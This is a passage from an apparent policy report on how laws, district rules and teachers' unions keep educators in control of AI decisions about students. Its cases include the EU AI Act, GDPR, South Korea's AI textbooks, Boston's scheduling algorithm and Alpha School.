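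The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, kept the prohibitions in the city's policy for the 2026–27 school year. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* bars staff from using AI for "placement, promotion, graduation, and other decisions about students", as well as for grading and behaviour monitoring. Qualified professionals develop all special education documents. The policy also does not allow students to use generative AI before ninth grade and limits its use in high school, but it exempts assistive technology that a student receives under an IEP or Section 504 plan.

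The bar on using AI for decisions about students, read literally, would rule out even a tool that only informs a teacher. The March guidance seems to have been less strict. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use for Teachers* reports that the teacher responsible for the class determines what a student knows and that AI-generated data is "advisory only". If advice is allowed, a teacher may look at a grade proposed by AI as long as she decides for herself. The city then has the same problem as Oklahoma in telling whether a teacher made the decision or only approved the tool's proposal.

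The city also does not routinely check whether a tool lets the teacher decide. It must approve every tool before a school uses it with students, but Samuels acknowledges that the review currently covers only data privacy and security. The city plans to add checks for algorithmic bias, equity and instructional effectiveness, but these would not cover whether a teacher can inspect or override the output.

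### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. A company that sells a grading tool is a provider, and a school that uses it is a deployer.

The Act lists four uses in education as high-risk: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Grading and placement clearly fall within the list. Adaptive tutors may too, because evaluating learning outcomes includes cases where the results steer a student's learning. Whether the list covers early-warning systems is less certain. Predicting that a student will fail a course resembles evaluating learning, but predicting that a student will leave school may not. An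 AI detector used on homework may also fall outside the list, since homework is not a test.

A system on the list can be exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk and does not materially influence a decision. It can qualify by performing only a preparatory task, such as translating or indexing documents for the person who will assess them. It can also qualify by checking a teacher's completed grading for departures from her usual pattern, provided it doesn't replace or influence her assessment without proper human review.

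The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. This greatly narrows the exception in schools, because scoring individual students' risk from their attendance and grades is profiling. A system on the list that does this stays high-risk, even if the vendor describes the score as mere preparation for a counsellor's decision.

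Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns several of the design requirements into duties for providers. They must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the risk the Act calls automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to rejecting it.

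But Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. An adaptive tutor that assigns exercises without the teacher's approval could comply if the teacher can follow what it does and intervene. The Act requires that people be able to exercise control, whereas the rules in Oklahoma and New York City depend on whether they exercised it in a particular decision.

Article 26 requires a school, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The list does not include time, but a teacher who has an hour to check two hundred proposed grades could argue that she lacks support. The school must also tell students when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

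Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer, such as a school, for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A student placed in a lower track might qualify, but a student who simply disliked an exercise would not. Because the explanation must cover the decision as well as the software, a school couldn't meet the duty just by handing over the vendor's description of its algorithm.

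Schools and vendors don't yet have to meet these duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation will probably have little effect before then, because it depends on the same high-risk classification. The delay gives schools more time to train overseers but leaves current students with less protection.

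Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret this as covering inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the voice. A school may not use AI to judge from camera footage whether students are bored, even if a teacher reviews every result, because lawmakers judged the practice itself unacceptable. New York City's bar on using AI to monitor behaviour also applies regardless of human review.

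### When a score counts as the decision

Students in the EU already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where the exception is consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself, adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

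Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated, and so fall under Article 22, if human involvement is only token, such as a school having someone click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. This is close to the definition of meaningful oversight used here, although the guidelines, too, are not legally binding.

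The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, which estimated how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her only a general outline, arguing that the details were a trade secret and that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

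The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have had a gap in her protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

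School software often divides responsibility in the same way. Suppose a vendor calculates each student's chance of passing algebra, and a school nearly always follows the result when it places students. By the Court's reasoning, the vendor's score could count as the decision, even though a member of staff signs each placement. That reasoning does not automatically apply to schools, because the Court was interpreting Article 22 in a dispute about credit. A student would have to show that the placement affected her significantly and that staff relied heavily on the score.

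The judgment makes the pattern of past decisions important evidence. A school is in a stronger position if it can show that its staff rejected the software's recommendation in a fair number of cases, and why, than if it can produce only signatures. Schools therefore have a legal reason to record overrides, which also helps them find the tool's mistakes.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version permits more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act puts this test in statute, while in the EU it comes from guidelines and case law.

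### UNESCO, British exam boards and China

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest reach but the least power to enforce its guidance. Its member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, which states that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. Its *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023) recommends that governments protect human agency and suggests a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class. Neither document binds schools, and both matter mainly as models for ministries writing their own rules.

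England's Department for Education first published safety standards for generative AI products in schools in January 2025 and has since revised them. They are guidance for developers and schools, who have separate legal duties on child protection and data. The standards mainly cover whether a tool is safe for a child to use, including areas such as filtering harmful content, monitoring use, protecting data and testing products before release. A product could therefore meet most of them and still give a teacher no way to change a grade.

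The exam boards have a much more specific rule about who decides. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest boards in the UK, allows teachers to use AI to help mark the coursework that schools assess themselves, but AI may not be the sole marker. The teacher must review the whole piece of work, decide the mark regardless of what the tool proposed, and take responsibility for it. Schools must follow the Council's regulations to offer its members' qualifications, although the rule isn't a statute.

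This rule is narrow, but it is more precise about review than most of the laws. It specifies which decision must be reviewed and by whom, and it requires the reviewer to read all of the student's work. However, a teacher who reads every piece in full saves little time by using the tool.

China's education authorities published guidelines on generative AI in primary and secondary schools in May 2025. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, while older students get progressively more freedom to explore it. Teachers may use AI to assist their work but may not let it replace them as teachers, and they may not enter sensitive information such as exam questions or personal data. The guidelines are not legislation, but education authorities can make them compulsory for schools in practice. The guidelines do not set out how a teacher must check a tool's judgement of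 a student, whereas the British boards do.

### What happens if nobody reviews the output

The consequences depend on whether a rule exists to punish an institution, to correct a decision, or only to give advice.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires of people | If nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| US report, 2023 | Nobody | Recommends people in every loop | No legal consequence |
| US grant priority, 2026 | Grant applicants, when a competition uses it | No review | No consequence under the priority |
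| Oklahoma's law | School districts | AI is not the primary basis for high-stakes decisions | The district breaks state law |
| New York City's policy | The city's schools and staff | Professionals decide about students | Staff breach district policy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 | Trained people can oversee and override | Possible fines if oversight was inadequate |
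| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that handle personal data | Meaningful involvement in significant decisions | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK exam boards' rule | Schools offering their qualifications | The teacher reads the work and sets the mark | Possible malpractice case |

A company that breaches the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides how far its public bodies, including state schools, can be fined. The prospect of a large fine gives a vendor good reason to build an override, but fining the vendor does not move a student who has been put in the wrong mathematics class.

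Under the GDPR, a student, or a parent acting for them, can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for harm. South Carolina's bill would also let parents seek damages or a court order. New York City parents have a less formal route. Samuels directs them to take concerns to the school, its leadership team or the local education council.

A family can use any of these remedies only if it finds out that a tool was involved. The AI Act will require schools to tell students, and the Oklahoma Legislature has required districts to give parents written disclosures. Where no such duty exists, a student who gets a poor grade has no obvious reason to ask whether a person decided it.

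Even disclosure does little for the student who scored 65 when the early-warning system's cut-off was 70, because no counsellor made a decision about him that she could explain or he could contest. Rules on high-stakes decisions mostly apply when a school does something to a student. A rule would cover his case only if it treated the cut-off itself as a decision and required someone to review the students below it.

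## The case for keeping educators in control

Most rules that limit what AI may decide about a student leave the decision to a teacher or another professional, but they rarely explain why an educator should make it. Teachers' unions have argued most forcefully for keeping educators in control. The U.S. Department of Education took a similar view in 2023 when it called for humans in the loop, as have some researchers who study how people and AI can share decisions in education.

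### What the unions want

The National Education Association (NEA) is a union with about 3 million members in the United States. NEA (2024) announced that nearly 7,000 delegates met in July 2024 and approved the union's policy on AI. Under the policy, AI-generated data could be one factor among several in a high-stakes decision such as placement, graduation or discipline, but the decision itself would have to rest "primarily on the professional expertise and judgment of humans". The union also wants a diverse group of educators to take part in vetting, adopting and deploying AI tools, though it does not claim the leading role for them there.

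In July 2026, the American Federation of Teachers, which has 1.8 million members, passed *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution calling for a legally enforceable right to negotiate over which AI systems a school buys and how it uses and monitors them. The resolution also supports workers who refuse "unnecessary, unsafe or untested" systems that an employer brings in without consulting them.

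The AFT's position has hardened quickly. According to Sparks (2026), in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*, the union wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies in the summer of 2025, but by May 2026 its president was calling for wide limits on students' use of technology. The resolution opposes any AI that elementary students use directly. The union still promotes its National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI and has Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners.

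A union's control over AI can conflict with a teacher's. If a district agreed with its union to keep AI tutors out of elementary schools, a third-grade teacher who wanted one for her class would lose that choice. Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, puts more weight on the individual teacher. Its *Technology, artificial intelligence and the future of the teaching profession* (2024) says that teachers must be "trained, supported and trusted to make decisions" about the technology they use at work.

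Unions have an interest in protecting jobs and bargaining power, so their arguments are worth examining one at a time. Five arguments either recur in the unions' statements or follow from them. The unions seldom separate the power to choose a tool from the power to set it up or to decide an individual student's case, so the ratings in the table are an interpretation.

| Argument | Support for choosing the tool | Support for setting it up | Support for deciding the case |
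|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers know facts the data lack | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| A person can answer for the decision | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Teaching depends on a relationship | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Skill fades without use | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| A tool repeats its error across a district | Strong | Strong | Moderate |

### Facts missing from the data

A program that assesses children as they read aloud may misjudge a child whose regional accent was missing from its training data, an example Education Week takes from the 2023 federal report. The program may count correctly read words as mistakes and rate the child as a poor reader. A teacher who has heard the child read all year would know that the rating is wrong.

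Ninaus and Sailer (2022), in *Closing the loop*, explain how such an error arises. They describe an educational AI system as a loop. The system records data about a learner, detects a pattern, and then adapts the lesson or informs somebody. The results of the adaptation become new data, and the loop starts again. In one of their examples, an online course wrongly classifies a learner as having misunderstood a topic and makes her repeat the section. She may lose motivation or stop trusting the system. A better algorithm might not help if the data never included the fact that would have corrected the mistake.

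The argument assumes that the teacher has the missing fact and gives it the right weight. A primary teacher who spends all day with one class often does. A counsellor responsible for several hundred students may know little about most of them beyond what is in their files, and what she thinks she knows about a student may be prejudice.

Local knowledge matters most in decisions about individual students, where a teacher can compare it with the tool's output. It can also help when a school sets up a tool. If staff know that the office records students on a late bus as absent, they can warn the district before it feeds attendance records into an early-warning system. But knowing her students doesn't by itself make a teacher good at comparing competing products.

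Ninaus and Sailer favour "hybrid" decisions, in which people and AI check each other, over always letting the teacher prevail, because people also make mistakes. How much power to give the AI should depend on how much harm each kind of error could do. Wrongly judging a pupil unready for higher secondary school may close off years of education, while wrongly predicting that a student will pass may leave her without help she needs. Their perspective article draws on earlier research to offer a way to reason about how to divide the work between people and AI, but it does not test whether hybrid decisions are better.

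### A person who can give reasons

When a school puts a child in the lower mathematics class, his parents can ask the teacher why. They can point out something she overlooked, and she can change her mind. If she decided carelessly, the principal can hold her to account. Nobody can reason with software or hold it to account in this way, and its vendor is unlikely to meet with the parents.

The AFT calls for "human accountability" in the development and use of AI. It complains that workers often don't know how automated systems make decisions about their evaluation, workload or dismissal. Students and parents can make the same complaint about a grade or a placement, and the NEA wants schools to tell them which AI tools the schools use and how.

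Accountability requires that the reasons a teacher gives for a decision be the ones that led to it. If she accepted the software's recommendation for a student's placement and thought of reasons only when the parents called, those reasons played no part in the decision. This argument supports letting her make the decision, with time to think about it, but gives little support to requiring her to sign off on the software's recommendation.

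This argument also applies to the other two powers, but the person accountable for those decisions need not be a teacher. The administrator who set an early-warning system's cut-off should answer for it, and an elected school board may be the right body to answer for the purchase. The case for educator control is strongest when a decision depends on professional judgment, such as whether a student's work shows he is ready for algebra.

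### The relationship between teacher and student

Education International's resolution states that "nothing can replace the relationship between a student and an educator". NEA argues that people build knowledge through social contact, so a tool that weakens the connection between students and educators also weakens learning. NEA wants schools to reject such tools.

A teacher who grades thirty essays learns which students can't organise an argument and which have lost interest, and may notice that one is in trouble at home. If an AI tool grades them and writes the comments, she has to learn these things some other way. Her students may also put less effort into an essay if they think no person will read it.

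Whether this happens depends on what the school does with the time saved. Teachers who keep the time can talk with their students more, as the workshop participants in Viberg and colleagues' account hoped, but a district could instead use it to justify larger classes. The AFT wants public money to go to smaller classes and mental health support before "unproven or harmful" AI.

Letting teachers override an AI tutor does little to protect their relationships with students. A teacher could change every exercise the tutor assigns and still hardly speak to a student who spends the lesson looking at a screen. The relationship depends more on whether the school uses the tutor at all, for which lessons and for how long. The argument therefore mainly supports giving teachers a say in choosing the tool and, to a lesser extent, in setting it up.

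### Skills that fade without use

One argument for keeping educators in control is that teachers may lose skill over several years of working with an AI tool. A teacher who reads and grades essays herself keeps practising the judgement she needs to notice a bad grade. If she only approves grades that an AI tool proposes, she practises less, and a new teacher may never acquire the skill. The school would still have a human in the loop, but she would become less and less able to tell when the tool was wrong.

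The unions provide little evidence for the deskilling argument. The AFT lists "deskilling" among the threats from automation, mainly as part of a warning about precarious and lower-paid work. Education International warns that excessive use of technology can cause dependency and a loss of cognitive skills, but cites no research on teachers. This is the most speculative of the five arguments, though the mechanism is plausible.

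It also depends on the skill remaining worth having. Few people worry that teachers who use a spreadsheet have become worse at averaging marks by hand. But as long as schools rely on teachers to catch the software's mistakes in judging essays, they can't let teachers' own ability to judge essays decline.

If the argument is right, approving proposals doesn't give teachers enough practice, so they need to decide some cases from scratch. A school could have its grading tool hide the proposed grade until the teacher has entered her own, or have her grade every fifth essay without the tool. Both options would save less time than only approving proposed grades, and a school could do either even if the teacher hadn't chosen the tool.

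### Errors repeated across a district

Suppose that 50 teachers each listen to 20 children with a regional accent, and that one teacher in ten mistakes the accent for poor reading. Those five teachers would misjudge 100 of the 1,000 children. If the district instead uses one program for all the children, and that program has a one-in-ten chance of having the same fault, the expected number of misjudged children is still 100. But the program would misjudge either all 1,000 or none.

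The average understates the harm of the bad outcome because the harm lasts. A child whose teacher misjudges him this year will probably have a teacher next year who hears him correctly, but a faulty program will give him the same result every year until somebody fixes it, and he may well come to believe that result.

When teachers judge students in different ways, an error in one method reaches fewer students. None of the three unions makes this argument outright. Education International comes closest when it warns of a "risk of standardisation" from widespread AI and asks for policies that preserve teachers' freedom in how they teach, though its concern there is with teaching methods.

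The example depends on teachers making different mistakes. If most of them expect less of students from poor families, they make the same mistake across the district, and a software update can't fix it. A fault in a program is at least easier to find, by comparing the program's results for different groups, and the vendor can correct it everywhere at once.

This argument applies most to choosing and setting up the tool, because that is when a district decides how many students one fault can affect. Overriding the tool in individual cases helps only if teachers notice the fault. But putting teachers in charge of the purchase wouldn't be enough, since even excellent teachers could buy one faulty program for every school. NEA's policy addresses this risk more directly. It would have schools adopt an AI tool only if there is evidence that it works, or try it under an agreement to stop if the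 results are poor, and have educators reassess it regularly afterwards.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's national government tried to choose the tool for every school. In June 2023 the Ministry of Education announced AI textbooks, software that would adapt lessons to each student's level and pace and give teachers data to guide their students. The ministry planned to start in 2025 with subjects including mathematics, English and computing and to add more subjects by 2028, according to 홍's Korean newspaper report, *세금 1.4조 투입된 AI교과서, 결국 법정행…‘맞춤교육’ 3년 만에 손배소전*. Supporters hoped the textbooks would reduce families' dependence on expensive private tutoring, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*.

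Under this plan, teachers would still have decided how to respond to a student's data, but not whether to use the software. On 29 November 2024, after approving 76 AI textbooks, the ministry sent schools a letter telling them to select one for each subject concerned, along with a printed textbook. Schools could choose among publishers but could not opt out of AI textbooks (The Asia Business Daily, *Is AI Textbook 'Autonomous' Selection Justified?*).

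Parents had objected months earlier, in a petition that more than 56,000 people signed in May and June 2024. It cited the harm digital devices were already doing to children and asked for research on children's development as a whole. Teachers objected mainly to the lack of preparation. In a December 2024 survey by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers called the training inadequate, though the union opposed the policy and its respondents may not have been typical. The Asia Business Daily's *JeonGyoJo Chungnam Branch Demands Withdrawal of Hastily Introduced AI Digital Textbooks* reports that one of the union's regional branches also complained that the books did little more than replace handwriting with typing and touch.

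Some teachers' groups were more favourable. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports that the ministry had allocated $760 million over three years to train teachers, and that the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations welcomed this as a "balanced approach". The ministry had also dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and delayed social studies and science until 2027.

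The National Assembly first voted to take away the books' textbook status on 26 December 2024 (The Asia Business Daily, *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed*), but the acting president vetoed the bill. On 31 January 2025 the ministry made the books voluntary for that year. Schools began using them in March for English and mathematics in the third and fourth grades, and for those subjects and computing in the first year of middle and high school.

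By mid-February, 3,857 of 11,921 schools (32.4%) had chosen AI textbooks or planned to, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%*. National auditors found that, averaged across grades and subjects, 60% of students at schools that adopted the books never logged in between March and May, and only 8.1% used them on ten or more days. This may be partly because teachers who can't choose a tool can often still decide not to use it. Technical problems and the short notice may also have contributed.

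Adoption also varied widely by region, reaching 98% in conservative Daegu but only 8% in the more liberal Sejong. The teachers' union accused Daegu's education office of leaving the ministry's wording about free choice out of its letter to schools, and said principals there had pressed for adoption against the views of many teachers. If that is true, the decision passed from the ministry to local officials rather than to teachers.

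On 4 August 2025 the Assembly, now under a different government, passed a new amendment that limits the legal term "textbook" to printed books and e-books and classes AI textbooks as educational material (*AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill*, The Asia Business Daily, 2025). *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that the change removed the financial basis for schools' subscriptions. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* reports that 37% of schools used the books before they lost their status and under 20% did soon afterwards.

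The case is good evidence against imposing an untested tool on every school. The auditors found that the ministry had skipped trial runs and budgeted 1.4 trillion won (about $1 billion) for the preparations. The case is weaker evidence that teachers would have chosen well, because the books had official status for less than six months of teaching and adoption partly followed party politics. In a survey by the publishers and their trade association, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). The publishers had money at stake, and teachers who disliked the books had probably stopped using them, but the figure suggests that some teachers would have kept the books if they had been given the choice.

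The books had still not regained their status in late November 2026, when 박 (2026) reported in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* that publishers were cutting staff and the government had no new policy to support the industry. Publishers sued the state in June 2026 for about 200 billion won in damages. They had already filed a constitutional complaint in November 2025 with some teachers, parents and students, according to 홍 in *8000억 손실” AI교과서업체, 국가 상대 손배소*. A Seoul court dismissed two related suits in July and August 2026 without ruling on their merits, 박 reported in *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*. Schools may still use the books, but each principal now decides whether to do so and has to find the money.

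## The cases against relying on educators' control

The case for educators' control depends on having an educator available who can judge a tool's output well. Two groups of critics doubt that schools can count on this. One wants tools to act alone more often, because the required adult may be absent or less fair than the software. The other wants districts to justify a tool before anyone uses it, because it thinks a teacher's approval does little to protect students from a bad tool.

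### Help when no adult is there

In *The Department of Education Shouldn’t Treat Human in the Loop* (2023), Gillian Diebold objected to the federal recommendation to keep humans in the loop for every use of AI in education. She was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes restrictive rules on technology. Her main example is an AI tutor for after-school work. If an adult must be involved in every part of it, a student with no parent at home to help with homework, who has the fewest alternatives, loses the tutor as well.

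Diebold also challenged the U.S. Department of Education's use of a robot vacuum as its example of a machine that works without oversight. She replied that the owner decides where the vacuum runs and what kind of cleaning it does, and would only get in the way by joining in. A teacher could similarly choose an AI tutor's topics and limits on Monday and leave it to run on Tuesday evening. The teacher would still set up the tutor but would give up most of the power to decide what each student does next.

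This is a good argument against requiring a person to review each exercise before a student sees it, but the Department had not clearly asked for that. In one of the Department's examples, a teacher delegates feedback to the software and steps in when necessary. An AI tutor used in the evening could meet that standard if the teacher checked a summary the next morning. The student can also act as the human check if the tutor lets him skip a problem or ask for another explanation. A poor exercise wastes only a few minutes of his time, so the tutoring example gives little support to automating placement or discipline.

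Her other argument, which does concern larger decisions, is that always involving people can preserve unfair arrangements that software would have corrected. Her evidence is Boston's attempt to reschedule its schools.

### Boston's school start times

According to Diebold, poorer and minority students in Boston had more than their share of early school start times. An algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed the better times equally, but the public distrusted the opaque system and the district dropped its plans. The record supports parts of this account.

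In 2017 the district worked with MIT researchers on a schedule that would start high schools later, send young children home earlier, save money and treat racial groups more equally. The resulting plan would have changed start times at 84% of schools. The law professor Ellen Goodman describes its effects in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), published in The Regulatory Review. Under the old schedule, the desirable slot between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common start time only among white students, and only 39% of them had it. The plan would have given it to about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group.

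QUEST, a parents' group, concluded from the district's equity analysis that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose school start times between 8 and 9 a.m., and that more schools would open before 8. This conflicts with Diebold's account, so the gain in fairness is less certain than Diebold suggests.

Many families were angry about the new times themselves. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 a.m. instead of 9:30, and Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018* reports that some young students would have finished as early as 1:15 p.m. According to MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*, the plan did not account for whether parents could get to work on time or manage several children's schedules.

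The protesters did not represent the whole city. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls a photograph in which nearly all of them were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the public school population. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights lawyers' group, also opposed the plan. Their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times* argued that an assessment of racial equity has to include more than an equal distribution of start times. A 7:15 start may be a nuisance to a parent with flexible hours, while a parent on fixed shifts may lose her job or spend much of her wages on childcare.

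The superintendent withdrew the new bell times on 22 December 2017. In his letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he cited the disruption to family schedules and did not mention opacity. The district kept the algorithm's bus routing, which cut nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

Diebold's emphasis on opacity has some support. Ito had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. He came to think families would have considered the new schedule better overall if they had understood its aims. Goodman is less sure, and suggests that too many families might have rejected the change no matter how well it was explained.

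Boston's officials, not its software, made the decision. They chose the aims, the school committee approved the policy and the superintendent withdrew the new start times. Two of the algorithm's designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. They explain in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that earlier attempts had failed because of policy problems, even though the optimisation was excellent. They therefore built a system fast enough for officials to explore many schedules and see what each would cost. San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport.

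A majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved of the changes, according to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a release from INFORMS, the study's publisher. Delarue said the approach gave policymakers "real control over the process". The system's own designers evaluated it, and the two cities differ in many ways. Still, Diebold's best example of the drawbacks of human involvement led two of the people behind it to give officials more control.

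### Schools where software leads the teaching

Alpha School, a US chain of private schools, puts the case for delegation into practice by having AI software teach reading, maths and other academic subjects at each student's pace. Students spend about two hours a day on these subjects and the rest of the day on projects, sports and life skills. Adults called guides are in the room with students using the software to provide motivation and emotional support, but judging whether it has selected the right lesson is not their main job.

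Parents' reasons for choosing Alpha are easy to understand. One father told the Los Angeles Times (*No homework, textbooks or teachers*, 2026) that his three children had been bored at their public school and were below benchmarks in the basics. Joe Liemandt, the chain's principal and largest investor, says generative AI can fit lessons to each student's pace, interests, strengths and weaknesses. A teacher with thirty students can do this only roughly. Alpha claims its students can learn twice as much as their peers.

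Only 42% of students at Alpha's schools met the "2x" goal of learning twice as much as their peers in maths and reading, according to internal data cited in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026). That alone doesn't make the schools bad, since a student who learned 1.8 times as much as her peers would also miss the goal. It is harder to work out how much of the students' success comes from the software.

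Alpha chooses its students, and most of their families can pay between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. According to Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, the school's application material says applicants must function "within a typical range of ability and independence" and must never have been suspended or expelled. Applicants also spend a trial day at the school, which looks for "coachable" children. Students who meet these conditions would probably do well in many schools.

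A better test is Unbound Academy, a free charter school in Arizona that uses Alpha's model and can't select students in this way. (Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run.) The school opened in autumn 2025. The table compares the share of its students who were proficient on the state tests at the end of its first year with the figures in its charter application and the state average.

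| Subject | Expected starting level | First-year target | Result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

The scores are preliminary, and Meyer, who works for the curriculum company Amplify, notes that the students may have arrived further behind than the school expected. Proficiency rates also don't measure how much each student learned during the year. But the application based its targets on results at Alpha's affiliated schools, and the school missed both targets by a wide margin.

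The Texas Tribune (2026), in an investigation with the newsroom ProPublica, found a similar gap at Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter school that was already close to being shut down when it adopted Alpha's platform. An Alpha leader told state officials that 50% to 60% of the school's students now passed the state exams. But published results show that the share reaching the lowest passing level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share performing at grade level fell from 10% to zero. At Alpha's private campus in Brownsville, a poor city in South Texas, a leader said mastery had risen from 30% to 80% across grade levels, but the school's own report showed that increase only for second graders.

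This evidence weakens the claim that software-led teaching works for ordinary students. It is less useful for deciding who should control the software, because nobody has compared Alpha's platform used with guides to the same platform used with teachers who can change its lessons. Public school districts could make that comparison, since Arshad reports that about 2,600 public school students now use the software.

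### What state officials decided about Alpha

By spring 2026, Alpha had applied to open charter schools in at least ten states, and only Arizona had given approval. Reporters examined applications in six of these states, and officials in all six worried about what would happen to teachers' role. An official in Utah feared that the adults would act more like "a life coach". Many officials also doubted that two hours a day was enough, or that the model would suit students who were behind, had special educational needs or were still learning English.

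In January 2025, Pennsylvania's education department rejected Unbound Academy's application for an AI cyber charter school and called its model "untested," The 74 reports. The department also found no evidence of "sustainable support" for the school, according to Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025). That summer, the Texas State Board of Education rejected Alpha's bid by 10 votes to 3, although the state's education commissioner had recommended approval.

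Some of these objections had nothing to do with AI. Officials in at least two states disliked a plan for the school's founders to sit on its oversight board while the school paid their companies. The rejections show that most officials wanted stronger evidence before they would pay for teaching led by software, but they don't amount to a judgement that software should never lead the teaching.

Texas then funded Alpha through its new voucher programme, which gives families public money for private schooling. The programme accepted most of Alpha's more than 30 campuses in the state. It checks only that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has run for at least two years and gives annual standardised tests. According to DeGuzman's *Texas Sports Academy, Tied to AI-Driven Alpha School*, that academy had received $6.5 million by 30 October 2026, more than any other recipient. The board's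 doubts about AI didn't affect the outcome, because the law didn't require the programme to consider how a school teaches.

### A signature that protects nobody

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms (Green, 2021). He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making flawed tools seem safe.

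Suppose a district is considering placement software that underestimates students who changed schools during the year. Without a rule on oversight, the school board might ask whether the software is good enough to use. If a rule requires a teacher to approve each placement, the board can more easily approve the purchase, assuming that teachers will catch the mistakes. But the teacher has six minutes for each student and doesn't know about the fault, so she approves most of the recommendations, including the wrong ones.

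When a parent complains, the vendor can reply that its product only makes recommendations, and the district can say that a teacher made the decision. People will fault the teacher for missing the error if she accepts a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring the data if she rejects a right one. Green argues that oversight rules can shift the blame to front-line staff like her while the people who chose the tool escape it.

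Green repeated the concern about time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He said, for example, that the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule. The same is true of a teacher with two hundred proposed grades to check.

Green's argument depends heavily on evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, and much of that evidence comes from outside schools. A teacher who has known a student all year may do better than an official reading a stranger's file, though experiments on how often people defer to tools give some reason to doubt this. Giving up individual review also has a drawback, because a parent who thinks a placement is wrong needs somebody who can change it. Green's position is compatible with keeping that person, but he rejects treating her presence as proof that the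 tool is safe.

### Making the district prove its case

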